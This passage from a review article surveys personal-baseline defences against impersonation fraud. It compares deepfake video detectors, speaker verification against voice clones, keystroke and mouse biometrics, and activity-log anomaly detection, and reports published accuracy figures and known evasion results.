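MOTIF, the detector by Affatato and colleagues, develops the same idea. For each frame of a video, software fits a 3D model of a face and describes it with 150 numbers: 80 for the shape of the face, 64 for its expression, and six for the angle and position of the head. The software separately tracks 968 points on the lips. It subtracts each point's average position over three seconds, which removes the lips' resting shape and leaves only their movement.

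Two neural-network encoders, one for the face and one for the lips, convert each three-second stretch into a list of 192 numbers. Affatato and colleagues trained them only on real videos of about 5,500 people, none of whom appeared in the tests. They trained the encoders so that stretches would get similar lists if they showed the same person and different lists if they didn't. Most of the same-person pairs used in training came from separate recordings, which stopped the encoders from learning to recognise the recording instead of the person.

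To check a video of the director, MOTIF compares its lists with those from the director's reference videos. It gives most weight to features that hardly vary between the director's genuine videos. If the director's smile varies a lot but the jaw always moves in the same way, an unusual jaw movement counts for more than an unusual smile. MOTIF then expresses each of the two similarity scores as a number of normal spreads from the director's average, and takes the mean:

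z = (z_face + z_lips) / 2.

Although MOTIF measures movement, it seems to depend mainly on what a person looks like. The 80 face-shape numbers alone gave almost the same accuracy as all 150. Affatato and colleagues suspect that the shape numbers also capture some expression, because the software re-estimates them for every frame.

### Where a baseline helps

On original files, MOTIF had a lower mean AUC than LipForensics, the best of the four generic detectors it was compared with, but after heavy compression it had a higher one. Compression lowered MOTIF's mean AUC by 4.6 points and the generic detectors' by an average of 24.6. Two older personal detectors, ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics, lost only 3.1 and 1.1 points, which suggests that resistance to compression comes from comparing faces rather than from anything specific to MOTIF.

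The averages conceal large differences between types of forgery. This table gives the mean of the published AUCs for each type:

| Forgery | MOTIF, original files | LipForensics, original files | MOTIF, compressed | LipForensics, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 97% | 92% | 95% | 73% |
| Reenactment | 89% | 92% | 80% | 66% |
| Lip-sync | 83% | 98% | 76% | 77% |

MOTIF had an edge on face swaps even before compression. On lip-sync fakes, it was far behind on the original files and had no edge on the compressed ones. A baseline helps when the forgery changes something that the baseline records. A face swap can change the proportions of the whole face, which remain visible after compression removes fine detail. A lip-sync fake is closer to replay, because most of what the detector measures is genuine.

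MOTIF's accuracy depends on more than the type of forgery. Its AUC was 63.7% on the lip-sync videos in a collection called FakeAVCeleb, but 97.2% on those in the Korean collection KoDF, although the same generator made both. Picture quality may be part of the reason, since KoDF's videos are full HD and FakeAVCeleb's are 224 pixels wide. KoDF's videos also show each person in a single setting, according to Shiohara and colleagues, so a genuine test video should look much like the reference videos, and small changes may stand out more.

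The face-swap results may overstate how well MOTIF would catch a fraudster. Affatato and colleagues describe a face swap as replacing the protected person's face while keeping that person's movements. An impostor does the opposite by putting the director's face on an actor. A detector that relies mainly on face shape should more easily spot a stranger's face on the director's body than a good copy of the director's face on a stranger's body.

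MOTIF's lead on compressed video may be partly due to the age of the generic detectors it was compared with, the newest of which dates from 2022. Shiohara and colleagues tested their own personal detector, ExposeAnyone, against a set of generic detectors that included newer ones. On four collections of older types of fake, ExposeAnyone's mean AUC was 95.2%, compared with 91.0% for the best generic detector, which dated from 2025. ExposeAnyone lost only 2.0 points under severe compression, while one of the generic detectors lost 36.7.

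False alarms could still be a problem. Shiohara and colleagues also tried setting a cutoff in advance, two standard deviations from a person's average score on eight genuine videos. With this cutoff, ExposeAnyone classified about 91% of the test videos in KoDF correctly, half of which were fake. If genuine scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff would wrongly flag about 2% of genuine videos. A company with 1,000 video calls a day would get about 20 false alarms a day.

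### Recording the skin and the features

*CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that a baseline can also record the surface of the face. The software flattens the face in each frame into a map, so that features such as the left eye always fall in the same place however the head turns. An encoder learns from real videos of many people to fill in missing patches of these maps and to tell people apart. CUPID then looks for the closest match between the suspect video and ten genuine ones.

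The CUPID tests excluded lip-sync because it leaves the identity cues in a face unchanged. On the other forgeries, CUPID's mean AUC was 89.3% on original files and 86.1% after compression. The best scores from generic detectors were 94.6% and 70.9%. MOTIF's result was very similar, even though the two baselines record different things.

Variety in the reference footage mattered more than quantity. With one frame per video, going from one reference video to ten raised the AUC by 11 points on FakeAVCeleb and 7 on DeepSpeak, a more recent collection. Taking more frames from the same videos made little difference. Samples from one recording are strongly correlated, so a company would probably gain more from ten short clips of the director recorded on different days than from one long speech.

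CUPID did much worse on Korean speakers, with an AUC of 78.9% on KoDF's original files, compared with 92.2% for the best generic detector. It was still behind after compression. Affatato and colleagues suspect the cause is their training data, which includes few Koreans. A personal baseline can therefore work badly even with excellent footage of the person, if the encoder was trained on too few similar people. Boo and colleagues report that their detector, which uses both voice and face, worked across languages, so the problem may be avoidable.

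Lin, Yan and colleagues (*Guard Me If You Know Me*, 2025) tested still images of 22 people instead of video. Their detector, VIPGuard, is a language model that can also examine images. They trained it to describe facial features and compare faces, then taught it each protected person's face from 20 to 30 genuine photos. VIPGuard can point out what looks wrong, such as the thickness of the lips or the bags under the eyes.

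On faces generated by Kling AI, a commercial system, VIPGuard's AUC was 99.3%, against 77.5% for the best generic detector. On faces from GPT-4o, its lead was smaller, 89.0% against 83.6%. Two older personal detectors scored 45.3% and 58.6% on the GPT-4o faces, so genuine photos of the person were not enough by themselves. They weren't enough for the face-matching system ArcFace in the authentication game either. Some of VIPGuard's lead may come from its other training, which included fakes from two generators.

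### Looking for a face that changes

Software can use identity as a clue without enrolling anyone. Norman and Farid's software uses ArcFace to compare every frame of a video with every other frame. In a genuine video, nearly all pairs show a very similar face. In a face swap, the similarity may vary too much, perhaps because the likeness weakens when the head moves. It may also vary too little, perhaps because the forging software doesn't fully reproduce complex expressions.

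A classifier that used these differences was right 96.6% of the time on the kind of face swap it had learned from. On an unfamiliar collection, it was right 48.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Compressing the video to reduce its bitrate by a quarter cut the classifier's accuracy to 71.6%. Retraining on suitable examples fixed both problems, but a defender can't always get examples of a new forgery in time.

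This method could protect people who have no baseline, although it works best on videos of at least a minute. It shouldn't be able to catch a fake that shows the same slightly wrong face throughout, though comparing the fake with genuine footage might expose it. Norman and Farid expect forgeries to preserve identity better as the software moves from manipulating flat images to working in 3D. That would weaken their method and probably also personal detectors that rely on face shape.

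### The newest generators

Only Shiohara and colleagues seem to have published a test of personal detectors on a recent video generator that imitates real people. They compared their own detector, ExposeAnyone, with two older personal detectors and many generic ones. ExposeAnyone relies on how a person's face moves during speech. The researchers first trained a model on 445 hours of real video to link facial expressions to the sound of speech. They then added a small component for each protected person, which took less than 15 minutes to train on eight videos.

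To check a video, the software adds random noise to its measurements of the speaker's expressions. The model estimates what the noise was, once with the personal component and once without it. The score is

A = error with the personal component / error without it.

If the speaker really is the director, knowing how the director talks should reduce the error, so A should be low. Dividing by the error without the personal component corrects for some speech being harder to predict, whoever is talking.

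The researchers used OpenAI's Sora 2 to make fake videos of three public figures, including Sam Altman. ExposeAnyone had a mean AUC of 94.4%, compared with 81.0% for ID-Reveal and 71.3% for the best generic detector. It separated the real and fake clips of Altman perfectly, but its AUC was only 84.7% for the investor Mark Cuban. POI-Forensics, another personal detector, did little better than guessing.

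An edge of 23 points is large, but the test was small, with 12 real and 12 fake clips of each person. The real clips came from only four videos per person. Sora 2 is also more than a year old.

For some newer generators, the only results are for generic detectors. Shykula and colleagues tested nine such detectors on clips from seven systems, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The AUCs ranged from 44.0% to 69.7%. The highest came from a version of the detector in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, which had looked promising on 14 older sets of fakes.

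Outdated training seems to explain much of this failure. All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, released in 2019. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1 and from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine 1.0. It didn't improve on Kling 3.0, and retraining on a different open generator slightly lowered the average. Still, a well-trained generic detector might have done much better on Sora 2 than the ones ExposeAnyone beat, which would reduce the edge.

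Nobody seems to have tested a personal detector on the clips from Veo 3.1 or the other commercial systems in this collection. The clips wouldn't make a fair test, because the systems worked only from written descriptions and produced invented people who roughly resemble the original speakers. A fraudster would try to reproduce one particular person.

### Footage that the forger has too

Defenders have an edge in these studies because current forgeries still get some things wrong, such as the exact proportions of a face or the way it moves with speech. The edge can't come from secrecy, because a forger can watch the same speeches and interviews as the defender. Shiohara and colleagues even count it as an advantage of their approach that reference videos are often publicly available online.

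The edge from private baseline data may not last. In the authentication game, an authenticator can only guess once the forger has enough samples, and there may be hundreds of hours of video of a president. Real forgeries haven't reached that point because generators still make poor use of the footage. Better generators could reach it even if no more data leaks.

If the detector's software is public, a forger may not need a better generator. The forger can build a profile of the president from the same speeches, make many fakes and keep only the ones that pass. None of these studies tested a personal detector against this attack. Norman and Farid acknowledge that someone who knew about their method could alter each frame to get past it, though they think this would take some work.

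A private baseline should make that kind of rehearsal less reliable, because the forger couldn't calculate the defender's exact score. A company that records its video meetings may have many hours of the director talking to colleagues. Mannerisms vary with the setting, and these recordings show the director in the setting where a fraudulent call would take place. A bank that identifies customers by video may have a short clip of each.

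But this footage may not stay private. Anyone in a meeting could record it, and the video provider may store a copy. Even if nothing leaks, the director's public speeches may reveal most of what the detector measures. Face shape is much the same in a speech as in a meeting, so keeping the meetings secret would do little to protect a baseline like MOTIF's. Secrecy might better protect a baseline that records how the director reacts when a colleague interrupts.

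Gascon and colleagues varied how much of the target's email the forger had, but no published study seems to have done the same with video. Secrecy might matter most for people who rarely appear in public. A company could have hundreds of hours of meeting footage of its payroll manager, while a stranger might find only a photo. The photo may be enough to forge the manager's face, but it doesn't show how the manager moves.

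## Cloned voices and voice authentication

On a phone call, the clerk has only the caller's voice and words to go on. Some banks use speaker verification software, which checks whether the caller sounds like the person who recorded speech when enrolling. This can work very well against a thief who speaks in their own voice, but *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes it as highly vulnerable to generated speech unless a second system looks for signs that the speech is synthetic.

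### From a recording to a voiceprint

A neural network called a speaker encoder turns a recording into an embedding, much as LUAR does with text. One widely used encoder, ECAPA-TDNN, produces 192 numbers. The customer's voiceprint is the embedding of the enrolled speech, or the average embedding if there are several recordings. When someone calls, the software calculates how closely the new speech matches:

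s = (v · x) / (‖v‖ ‖x‖),

where v is the voiceprint and x is the embedding of the call. This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 minus the cosine distance. The caller passes if s is above a threshold.

Researchers often summarise a verifier's accuracy with the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine callers the software rejects equals the share of impostors it accepts. A bank would usually choose a stricter threshold, such as one that lets through only 1 in 10,000 strangers.

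The encoder is trained on recordings of thousands of people. Training rewards it for producing similar embeddings for the same person on a good microphone and a bad phone line, and different embeddings for different people. Nothing in this training requires it to detect whether a human produced the sound, so it may well learn to discard the faint traces of a speech generator along with the hum of a cheap phone.

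Developers of cloning software can also practise on the same kind of test that voice login uses. King explains that researchers commonly measure a clone's quality by comparing its embedding with the real speaker's, using encoders such as ECAPA-TDNN. A cloning system that improves on this measure also gets better at passing voice login.

### Clones against the verifier

*ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes the data for a public contest in detecting fake speech. Two of the 19 attacks in the data pushed a verifier's equal error rate above 50%, which means the clones tended to match the voiceprint better than new recordings of the real speaker did. The attackers had 200 recorded utterances from each target.

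*To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (2024) tested eight verifiers on 29 older attacks. Speech from neural networks was consistently harder to reject than speech from earlier methods. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in a more recent contest with 367 target speakers and 16 kinds of attack. An ECAPA-TDNN verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% against human impostors, but much higher rates against clones.

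Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, used the strict threshold of one stranger in 10,000. They cloned 50 Mandarin speakers with three free, open systems, using 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) of speech from each person:

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
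| Bert-VITS2 (text to speech) | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS (text to speech) | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC (changes the voice in a recording) | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two recordings of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. The threshold was probably near 0.58, since about half of the clones from the two weaker systems passed. Raising it to 0.7 would have stopped most of those clones but also turned away many genuine customers.

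These figures may not apply to any particular bank. Hong and colleagues describe their target as commercial verification, but they tested an ECAPA-TDNN model they had trained themselves on public data. They also gave every cloning system the same 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show how much a customer would gain from keeping recordings private.

### Looking for signs of synthesis

The second kind of system, often called a countermeasure, is a generic detector meant to detect whether a human produced the speech. A bank can require callers to pass both systems, or it can combine their scores. A forger then has to sound both like the customer and human to the software. However, each extra check also gives the bank another chance to reject the real customer by mistake.

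The ASVspoof 5 contest scored combined systems by a cost:

cost = 1.58*R* + 0.16*H* + 0.84*C*,

where *R* is the share of genuine callers rejected, *H* the share of human impostors accepted and *C* the share of clones accepted. The weights assume that 5% of attempts are clones and that letting in an impostor is ten times as bad as rejecting a customer. Accepting everyone costs 1.

The verifier alone had a cost of 0.69. Adding AASIST, a well-known countermeasure, only reduced the cost to 0.68. The best team that used only the contest's training data reduced it to 0.28, and the best team that could use outside data and large pretrained speech models reduced it to 0.076, which is about the cost of a system that makes each kind of error about 3% of the time. Much of this improvement probably came from better countermeasures, which don't use the baseline.

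A good countermeasure can still fail if its threshold is wrong. In the contest's separate track for countermeasures, the system that was best at scoring real speech above fake would have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers calculated from the expected costs, because its scores were on a different scale from the threshold. The contest didn't require the scales to match, and adjusting the scores is easy with suitable examples, but a bank has to set its threshold before it has examples from the next voice generator.

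Like other generic detectors, countermeasures perform poorly on unfamiliar generators. Hong and colleagues trained one on their three cloning systems, and its equal error rate on new speakers was 0.83%. On speech from eight other generators, the rate was 24.84%, although that test had only 326 clips. King notes the same pattern in the first ASVspoof contest, in 2015, where detectors were nearly perfect on familiar systems and very poor on an unfamiliar one.

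Some newer countermeasures do better. In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several on the same noisy celebrity speech and tested them on fakes from ASVspoof 5. One, built on a model of speech, had an equal error rate of 0.06% on data like its training data but 11.9% on the ASVspoof 5 data. Another, built on a larger model of sounds in general, had rates of 0.15% and 1.2%. The ASVspoof 5 fakes date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show how well it would detect fakes from the latest commercial generators. If it did as well on those, a personal baseline would add little.

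### What people hear

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of US voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs' technology, told them not to vote in a primary election. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested the company's cloning service on 220 people's voices, using only two recorded responses to make each clone.

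In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes to every pair of real clips from one person, 83% of pairs that matched a real speaker with their clone, and 11% of pairs from different people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Longer clips and unscripted clips were easier to judge.

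These listeners didn't know the speakers and had only one short clip for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how well a clerk would do with the director's voice. The first group also didn't know that any of the voices might be artificial, which is probably true of most people who answer a fraudulent call. Warning people may not be enough, though. According to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but didn't help them recognise it.

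Professional training and forensic software don't solve the problem either. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) worked with two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. When the examiners listened to Czech recordings without a reference, one correctly judged all 16 genuine sentences but identified only 4 of the 16 complete ElevenLabs clones as fake. The other identified all 16 clones but called 11 of the 16 genuine sentences fake.

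The first examiner then compared 20 Czech recordings with genuine speech, using the usual forensic software, which calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 means the evidence favours the same speaker. Four genuine recordings had ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four complete ElevenLabs clones, each made from about three minutes of speech, had ratios of 14.9 and 32.7. The examiner knew the set included fakes but didn't flag either clone as synthetic. One of the two had an average pitch of 114 Hz, compared with 88 Hz in the reference.

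As in the authorship tests, the ratio doesn't account for skilled imitation, so a good clone looks like the same person. The software can also miss a forgery when most of the recording is genuine. When Malinka and colleagues replaced one sentence in four with an ElevenLabs clone, all four recordings had ratios between 6.6 and 85.7, and the examiner flagged only one of them.

The study had four speakers and one examiner, so it can't show how often this happens in real cases. The clones also date from 2024, so current ones may be harder to detect.

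### Using a person's own recordings against a clone

A speaker encoder can still help to detect clones. Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification*, used several encoders as personal detectors, including ECAPA-TDNN and the audio part of POI-Forensics. They compared these with three generic detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 2019. The table shows the AUCs of the best generic detector overall and of two personal ones:

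| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | FakeAVCeleb | Clips found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best generic detector overall | 99.4% | 67.3% | 72.1% |
| ECAPA-TDNN with the person's recordings | 84.8% | 86.2% | 79.2% |
| POI-Forensics with the person's recordings | 96.1% | 85.8% | 91.9% |

The personal detectors had an edge only when the generic one faced unfamiliar fakes.

ECAPA-TDNN could detect clones here but accepted many in Hong and colleagues' test, and the login threshold can explain why. Genuine speech tended to score higher than the clones, but a threshold designed to keep out strangers can be far too low to separate the two. A higher threshold would cause many false alarms, since even POI-Forensics had an equal error rate of 15% on the clips found online.

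When the software averaged a person's recordings into one voiceprint, performance on the online clips levelled off at about 20 recordings, but it kept improving with more recordings when the software compared the suspect speech with each one and took the closest match. A bank that keeps only an average therefore discards useful information about how much a person's voice varies.

Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, compare individual speech sounds, or phonemes, such as the vowel in "cat". Their software cuts 100 genuine utterances into phonemes and stores an embedding of each one. It does the same with the suspect speech, finds the closest stored example of each phoneme and averages the distances:

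D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N,

where N is the number of phonemes in the suspect speech and each d is the cosine distance to the closest stored example. A large D suggests a fake. The method can also show an investigator which sounds are unlike the speaker's usual ones.

The phoneme method's equal error rate ranged from 17.6% to 27.5% on four sets of fakes. A personal method that used one embedding for each whole recording did better on two sets, especially ASVspoof 2019, where the phoneme method often had less than a second of usable speech. The phoneme method handled background noise much better. Salvi and colleagues didn't include a generic detector, so their experiment can't measure the edge that private baseline data gives over one.

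*Profiling the Voice* (2026) provides that comparison. For each phoneme, the software learns the person's normal range of pronunciation, and it relies most on the 12 phonemes the person pronounces most consistently. In two tests, one on ten Chinese public figures and the other on English-speaking public figures, the software used only 1% of each person's genuine speech. For the Chinese figures, that was an average of 34 utterances, or about four minutes, per person.

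| Detector | AUC, Chinese | AUC, English |
|---|---|---|
| Best of nine published generic detectors | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| Best generic detector built on a large speech model | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| The same detector with personal profiles | 92.9% | 98.2% |

The detector that uses baseline recordings outperforms the nine published detectors by more than 30 points, but it outperforms the best generic detector in the paper by only 4.5 points in Chinese and about 2.5 in English. The smaller figures better measure what the recordings add, because the detector is otherwise the same. These results are good evidence that a baseline can help, but also that much of its apparent advantage can come from comparing it with weak alternatives.

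These detectors are also sensitive to the quality of the baseline. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) warns that old recordings, or ones made in different acoustic conditions, greatly increase the risk of false alarms. It also notes that the right threshold often depends on the number and quality of the reference recordings. A bank that enrolled a customer on a landline ten years ago may have a baseline that no longer matches the customer's voice or phone.

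### What is left of voice login

The voiceprint test seems to have failed more badly than the baseline behind it. Suppose the verifier in Hong and colleagues' experiment accepts 95% of genuine customers. A customer is then 9,500 times as likely as a stranger speaking normally to pass, but only 1.15 times as likely as a Bert-VITS2 clone. If the bank expects clones, a pass is almost worthless as proof of identity, but a failure is informative because the clone is about 3.5 times as likely to fail as the customer. A bank could stop treating a match as proof and still treat a mismatch as a reason for suspicion.

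This would also make false alarms less harmful, since a customer who fails one check can go through another instead of losing access. Hong and colleagues, two of whom work for the Chinese online bank WeBank, conclude that voiceprints alone are unlikely to provide reliable protection and recommend combining them with synthesis detection and other forms of authentication. Their position is milder than Sam Altman's, but both imply that a bank shouldn't move money just because a voice matches.

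Asking the caller to read out a random number stops a fraudster from replaying a recording, but it does little against voice cloning. Text-to-speech software can read any number in the customer's voice, and voice conversion can make the fraudster's own speech sound like the customer's. The bank could instead ask for a sound that cloning software handles badly, perhaps a whisper or a laugh. That might work for a while, but the next generator may not have the same weakness.

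Call history should help more. A bank may know which number a customer usually calls from, when they call and what they call about. As with email, a stranger would have to guess these habits, and a better voice generator wouldn't help. But callers can fake their caller ID, and someone who has stolen the bank's records may know the rest. Speaker verification tests normally use only the audio, so they don't measure how much call history would add.

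A secret key stored on the customer's phone offers stronger protection. The bank's app can use the key to confirm a request, and a fraudster can't reproduce it from recorded speech. This protection should last as cloning improves, as long as the fraudster doesn't gain control of the phone, but it doesn't depend on the voice baseline. The finance clerk gets similar protection by calling the director back, because even someone with a perfect clone of the director's voice can't answer that call without taking over the director's phone or number.

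## Typing, pointer movement and activity logs

A thief who takes over the director's phone or computer can answer the clerk's call and use any secret key stored on the device. But the thief still has to type, move the pointer and open files, and may do these things differently from the director. Software can compare these habits with the director's baseline all day, so it might notice an intruder long after login.

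Some of these habits leak less easily than email or speech. A stolen email contains the director's words but not the director's typing rhythm. However, any web page the director types into can record the timing of each keystroke. *A Review on Secure Authentication Mechanisms for Mobile Security* describes experiments showing that malicious insiders can trick people into revealing their typing data. With software guiding them as they typed, attackers could then imitate the victim's rhythm well enough to pass the typing check for many passwords.

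### Typing rhythm as a baseline

The two basic measurements are how long each key stays down and how long the gap is before the next key, as *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) explains. A simple detector compares each timing with the person's average and divides the difference by the person's normal spread. It then adds up the results:

score = |x₁ − μ₁|/σ₁ + |x₂ − μ₂|/σ₂ + …

Suppose the director's password begins with "dir", and someone types it on the director's laptop:

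| Timing | Director's average | Normal spread | New attempt | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D held down | 95 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms | 0.5 |
| Gap from D to I | 120 ms | 20 ms | 180 ms | 3.0 |
| I held down | 80 ms | 8 ms | 84 ms | 0.5 |
| Gap from I to R | 200 ms | 60 ms | 260 ms | 1.0 |

The score is 5.0. Both gaps are 60 milliseconds too long, but the first counts three times as much because the director is usually more consistent there. If the timings vary independently and follow bell curves, the director's own attempts will average about 3.2, so 5.0 is suspicious but far from proof. A forger who matched every average exactly would score 0, which the real director would almost never do, and would get past a detector that rejects only high scores.

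*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of score and three more complex detectors on data from 85 people, who typed 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. A ten-character password provided 54 measurements. The impostors in the test weren't trying to imitate anyone. Even so, when the baseline and the test came from the same week, the best detector had an equal error rate of 14.6% and the worst 27.2%. At the best detector's rate, a company with 1,000 genuine logins a day would wrongly challenge about 146 of them.

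After a gap of seven weeks, the error rates had risen to 25.5% and 37.1%. Practice may explain part of this rise, since the seven-week gap compares people's last week with their first, when the passwords were new to them. Parkinson and colleagues contrast typing with fingerprints, which changed very little over as long as twelve years in a study of more than 15,000 people.

All four detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy, and their ranking never changed. A company would therefore gain more from choosing an accurate detector and re-enrolling people every few weeks than from looking for one that loses accuracy slowly.

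### Pointers, phones and places

A mouse detector records the pointer's position many times a second and can calculate speed and direction from it. The detectors in *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024) worked better with speed and direction than with raw positions. *From Clicks to Security* (2024) lists earlier mouse detectors with AUCs from 86% to 95.8%.

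Phones provide more to measure. A detector that combined touch, gestures, movement and power consumption had an equal error rate of 6.1–6.9% on 59 people, according to *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026). The same paper cites research in which people's app traffic, nearby Bluetooth devices and Wi-Fi networks remained distinctive for 19 months, and Wi-Fi alone identified people with up to 93% accuracy.

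So a record of where someone goes may stay useful much longer than a record of how they type. Location is also a separate check from typing. A thief in another country will struggle to connect to the director's home Wi-Fi, however well they imitate the director's typing. But if the thief is controlling the director's own phone remotely, the phone will still be on the right network.

Enrolment can be a nuisance because people have to repeat an action until the software has enough examples. *UserBoost* (Webber, Sturgess and Martinovic, 2024) trained a neural network to generate extra examples from a few of a person's real wrist gestures, which reduced the number of real gestures needed by more than 40% without increasing the error rates. A forger with a few stolen gestures might be able to use the same kind of generator.

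### What forgers managed with different amounts of knowledge

An early experiment with handwriting shows how misleading a test without forgers can be. Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti, in *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (2006), collected 11,038 samples from 50 people writing short phrases on tablet computers. Their software checked 36 features of the shape and timing of the writing. The researchers then tried increasingly capable forgers:

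| Forger | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Other people writing the phrase normally | 5.5% |
| People who had seen a picture of the target's writing | 6.0% |
| People who had watched a replay of the target writing | 7.9% |
| Talented forgers with under two hours' training and practice | 20.6% |
| Software with about seven of the target's samples | 27.4% |

Seeing the target's writing helped forgers very little until they had the skill to use it. The software in the last row never saw the target write the phrase it forged. It reassembled pieces of the target's other writing, and used statistics from people with a similar style to decide details such as the spacing and timing between letters. The error rates are out of date, but the experiment was an early example of the modern problem, because a few samples from the target and many from other people helped a forger more than a recording of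 exactly what to imitate.

In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha forged typing using only statistics about how people in general type. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) lists a success rate of about 50% for their attack, so a forger with no samples of the target's typing can sometimes do well. It also lists two attacks that used the target's own typing profile, which succeeded 20–40% and about 60% of the time, and one that used a neural generator, which succeeded more than 60% of the time. These attacks faced different detectors, so comparing their success rates doesn't show how much a stolen profile helps.

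Forged mouse movements have also gotten past detectors. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a statistics-based attack in which 26.4% to 61.5% of the forged movements passed, depending on the data and the detector.

Condrey's experiment tested generic detectors, which checked only whether a human had typed something. Their main measurement was the spread of the gaps between keystrokes divided by the average gap. This ratio averaged 0.99 for real people and 0.15 for simple typing software, so the detectors separated the two perfectly. Condrey then forged keystroke timings using data from other people's typing. The forgeries' ratios averaged between 0.58 and 0.88, and the detectors accepted at least 99.8% of them as human.

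A stricter threshold of 0.8 would have rejected 16.3% of real people and still passed 59% of the forgeries from a small neural network. A person can also defeat such a detector by retyping a chatbot's text, because human typing doesn't show who wrote the words. A thief typing on the director's stolen laptop would also pass any test for human typing.

Personal baselines may give defenders an edge in detecting forged typing. Condrey's forgeries only had to pass as human typing, whereas a personal detector would have compared them with one person's habits. The older attacks on personal detectors succeeded less often than Condrey's. But no published study seems to have tested the same forger against both kinds of detector, or a recent generator with different numbers of leaked typing samples. The size of the edge is therefore unknown, and so is how much of it depends on secrecy.

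### Stealing the profile instead of the samples

If a company deletes the original samples and keeps only a profile, that may not be enough to limit the damage from a breach. Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher (2024), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics*, study attackers who steal embeddings of speech or handwriting and try to work backwards from them to an input that will pass as the person's.

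An earlier attack on a system that recognises people by how they draw digits depended mostly on access to the company's software. The system's normal equal error rate was 20.18%. At the same threshold, it accepted 87.48% of forgeries from an attacker who had stolen the profiles and could run samples through the software. Without access to the software, the attacker succeeded only 21.07% of the time, barely more often than an ordinary impostor.

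A stolen voiceprint can be even more useful to an attacker. Attackers with one who could also run the software succeeded up to 99.74% of the time against a speaker verifier with a normal equal error rate of 2.31%.

The meaning of each number in an embedding depends on the network that produced it, so a thief without that network can't readily interpret stolen profiles. Thebaud and colleagues try to get around this by aligning the stolen profiles with those from a similar network of their own, and they call the results promising. Keeping the software secret may therefore become a weaker protection for companies that rely on it, though there is still reason not to give outsiders unlimited use of the software.

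### Hiding a harmful act in normal activity

A baseline can also describe what an account or program does. For an account, the log might record which files the director opens, at what hours and from which computers. For a program, it might record system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. One influential method stores every sequence of six consecutive calls that the program makes in normal use, then later counts how many new sequences appear.

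Wagner and Soto (2002) showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* how an intruder might avoid such a detector. In what they called a mimicry attack, the intruder takes control of a program and places harmful actions in a sequence that the detector accepts as normal. They adapted an existing attack in this way, and a detector called pH missed it.

They also argued that a program's baseline is hardly private, even if it never leaves the company. A program behaves much the same on any computer with the same operating system and settings, so an intruder can learn what is normal by studying similar computers. That weakens the defender's advantage, at least for standard software. The director's working habits are harder to learn from outside, but an intruder in the director's account may be able to read months of history.

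Modern detectors use much more context. They build a graph of which programs started which others, what files they used and where they connected, then learn what normal graphs look like. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five of these detectors with more than 100 attack samples. They evaded every detector every time by surrounding the attacks with activity that resembled legitimate work, without changing the harmful actions. Combining several detectors didn't reliably stop the attacks either.

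To keep the analysis fast, each detector reduces the graph to a summary, which loses some of the context that would expose the attack. The intruder can also add as much harmless activity as needed, for example by having a computer open a thousand ordinary files. In Barni and Tondi's game, by contrast, the attacker can alter the material only by a limited amount. Forged messages have a similar limit, because adding a thousand ordinary sentences to an urgent payment request would make it useless.

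*MirGuard* (2025), which proposes a more robust detector, still describes learned detectors of this kind as vulnerable to manipulated graphs. A company may do better by checking the harmful act separately, however normal everything around it looks. For example, if the director's account sends money to a bank account the company has never paid, the company can flag the unfamiliar recipient even when the surrounding file activity is ordinary.

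### Unusual doesn't mean malicious

Activity monitoring also produces false alarms, whether or not intruders try to hide. Sommer and Paxson (2010) pointed out in *Outside the Closed World* that an anomaly detector finds activity that differs from the past, and that such activity is often harmless. The director might open hundreds of payroll files on a Sunday because the company is about to be sold. The detector would flag this as an attack because it is unusual, even though it is legitimate.

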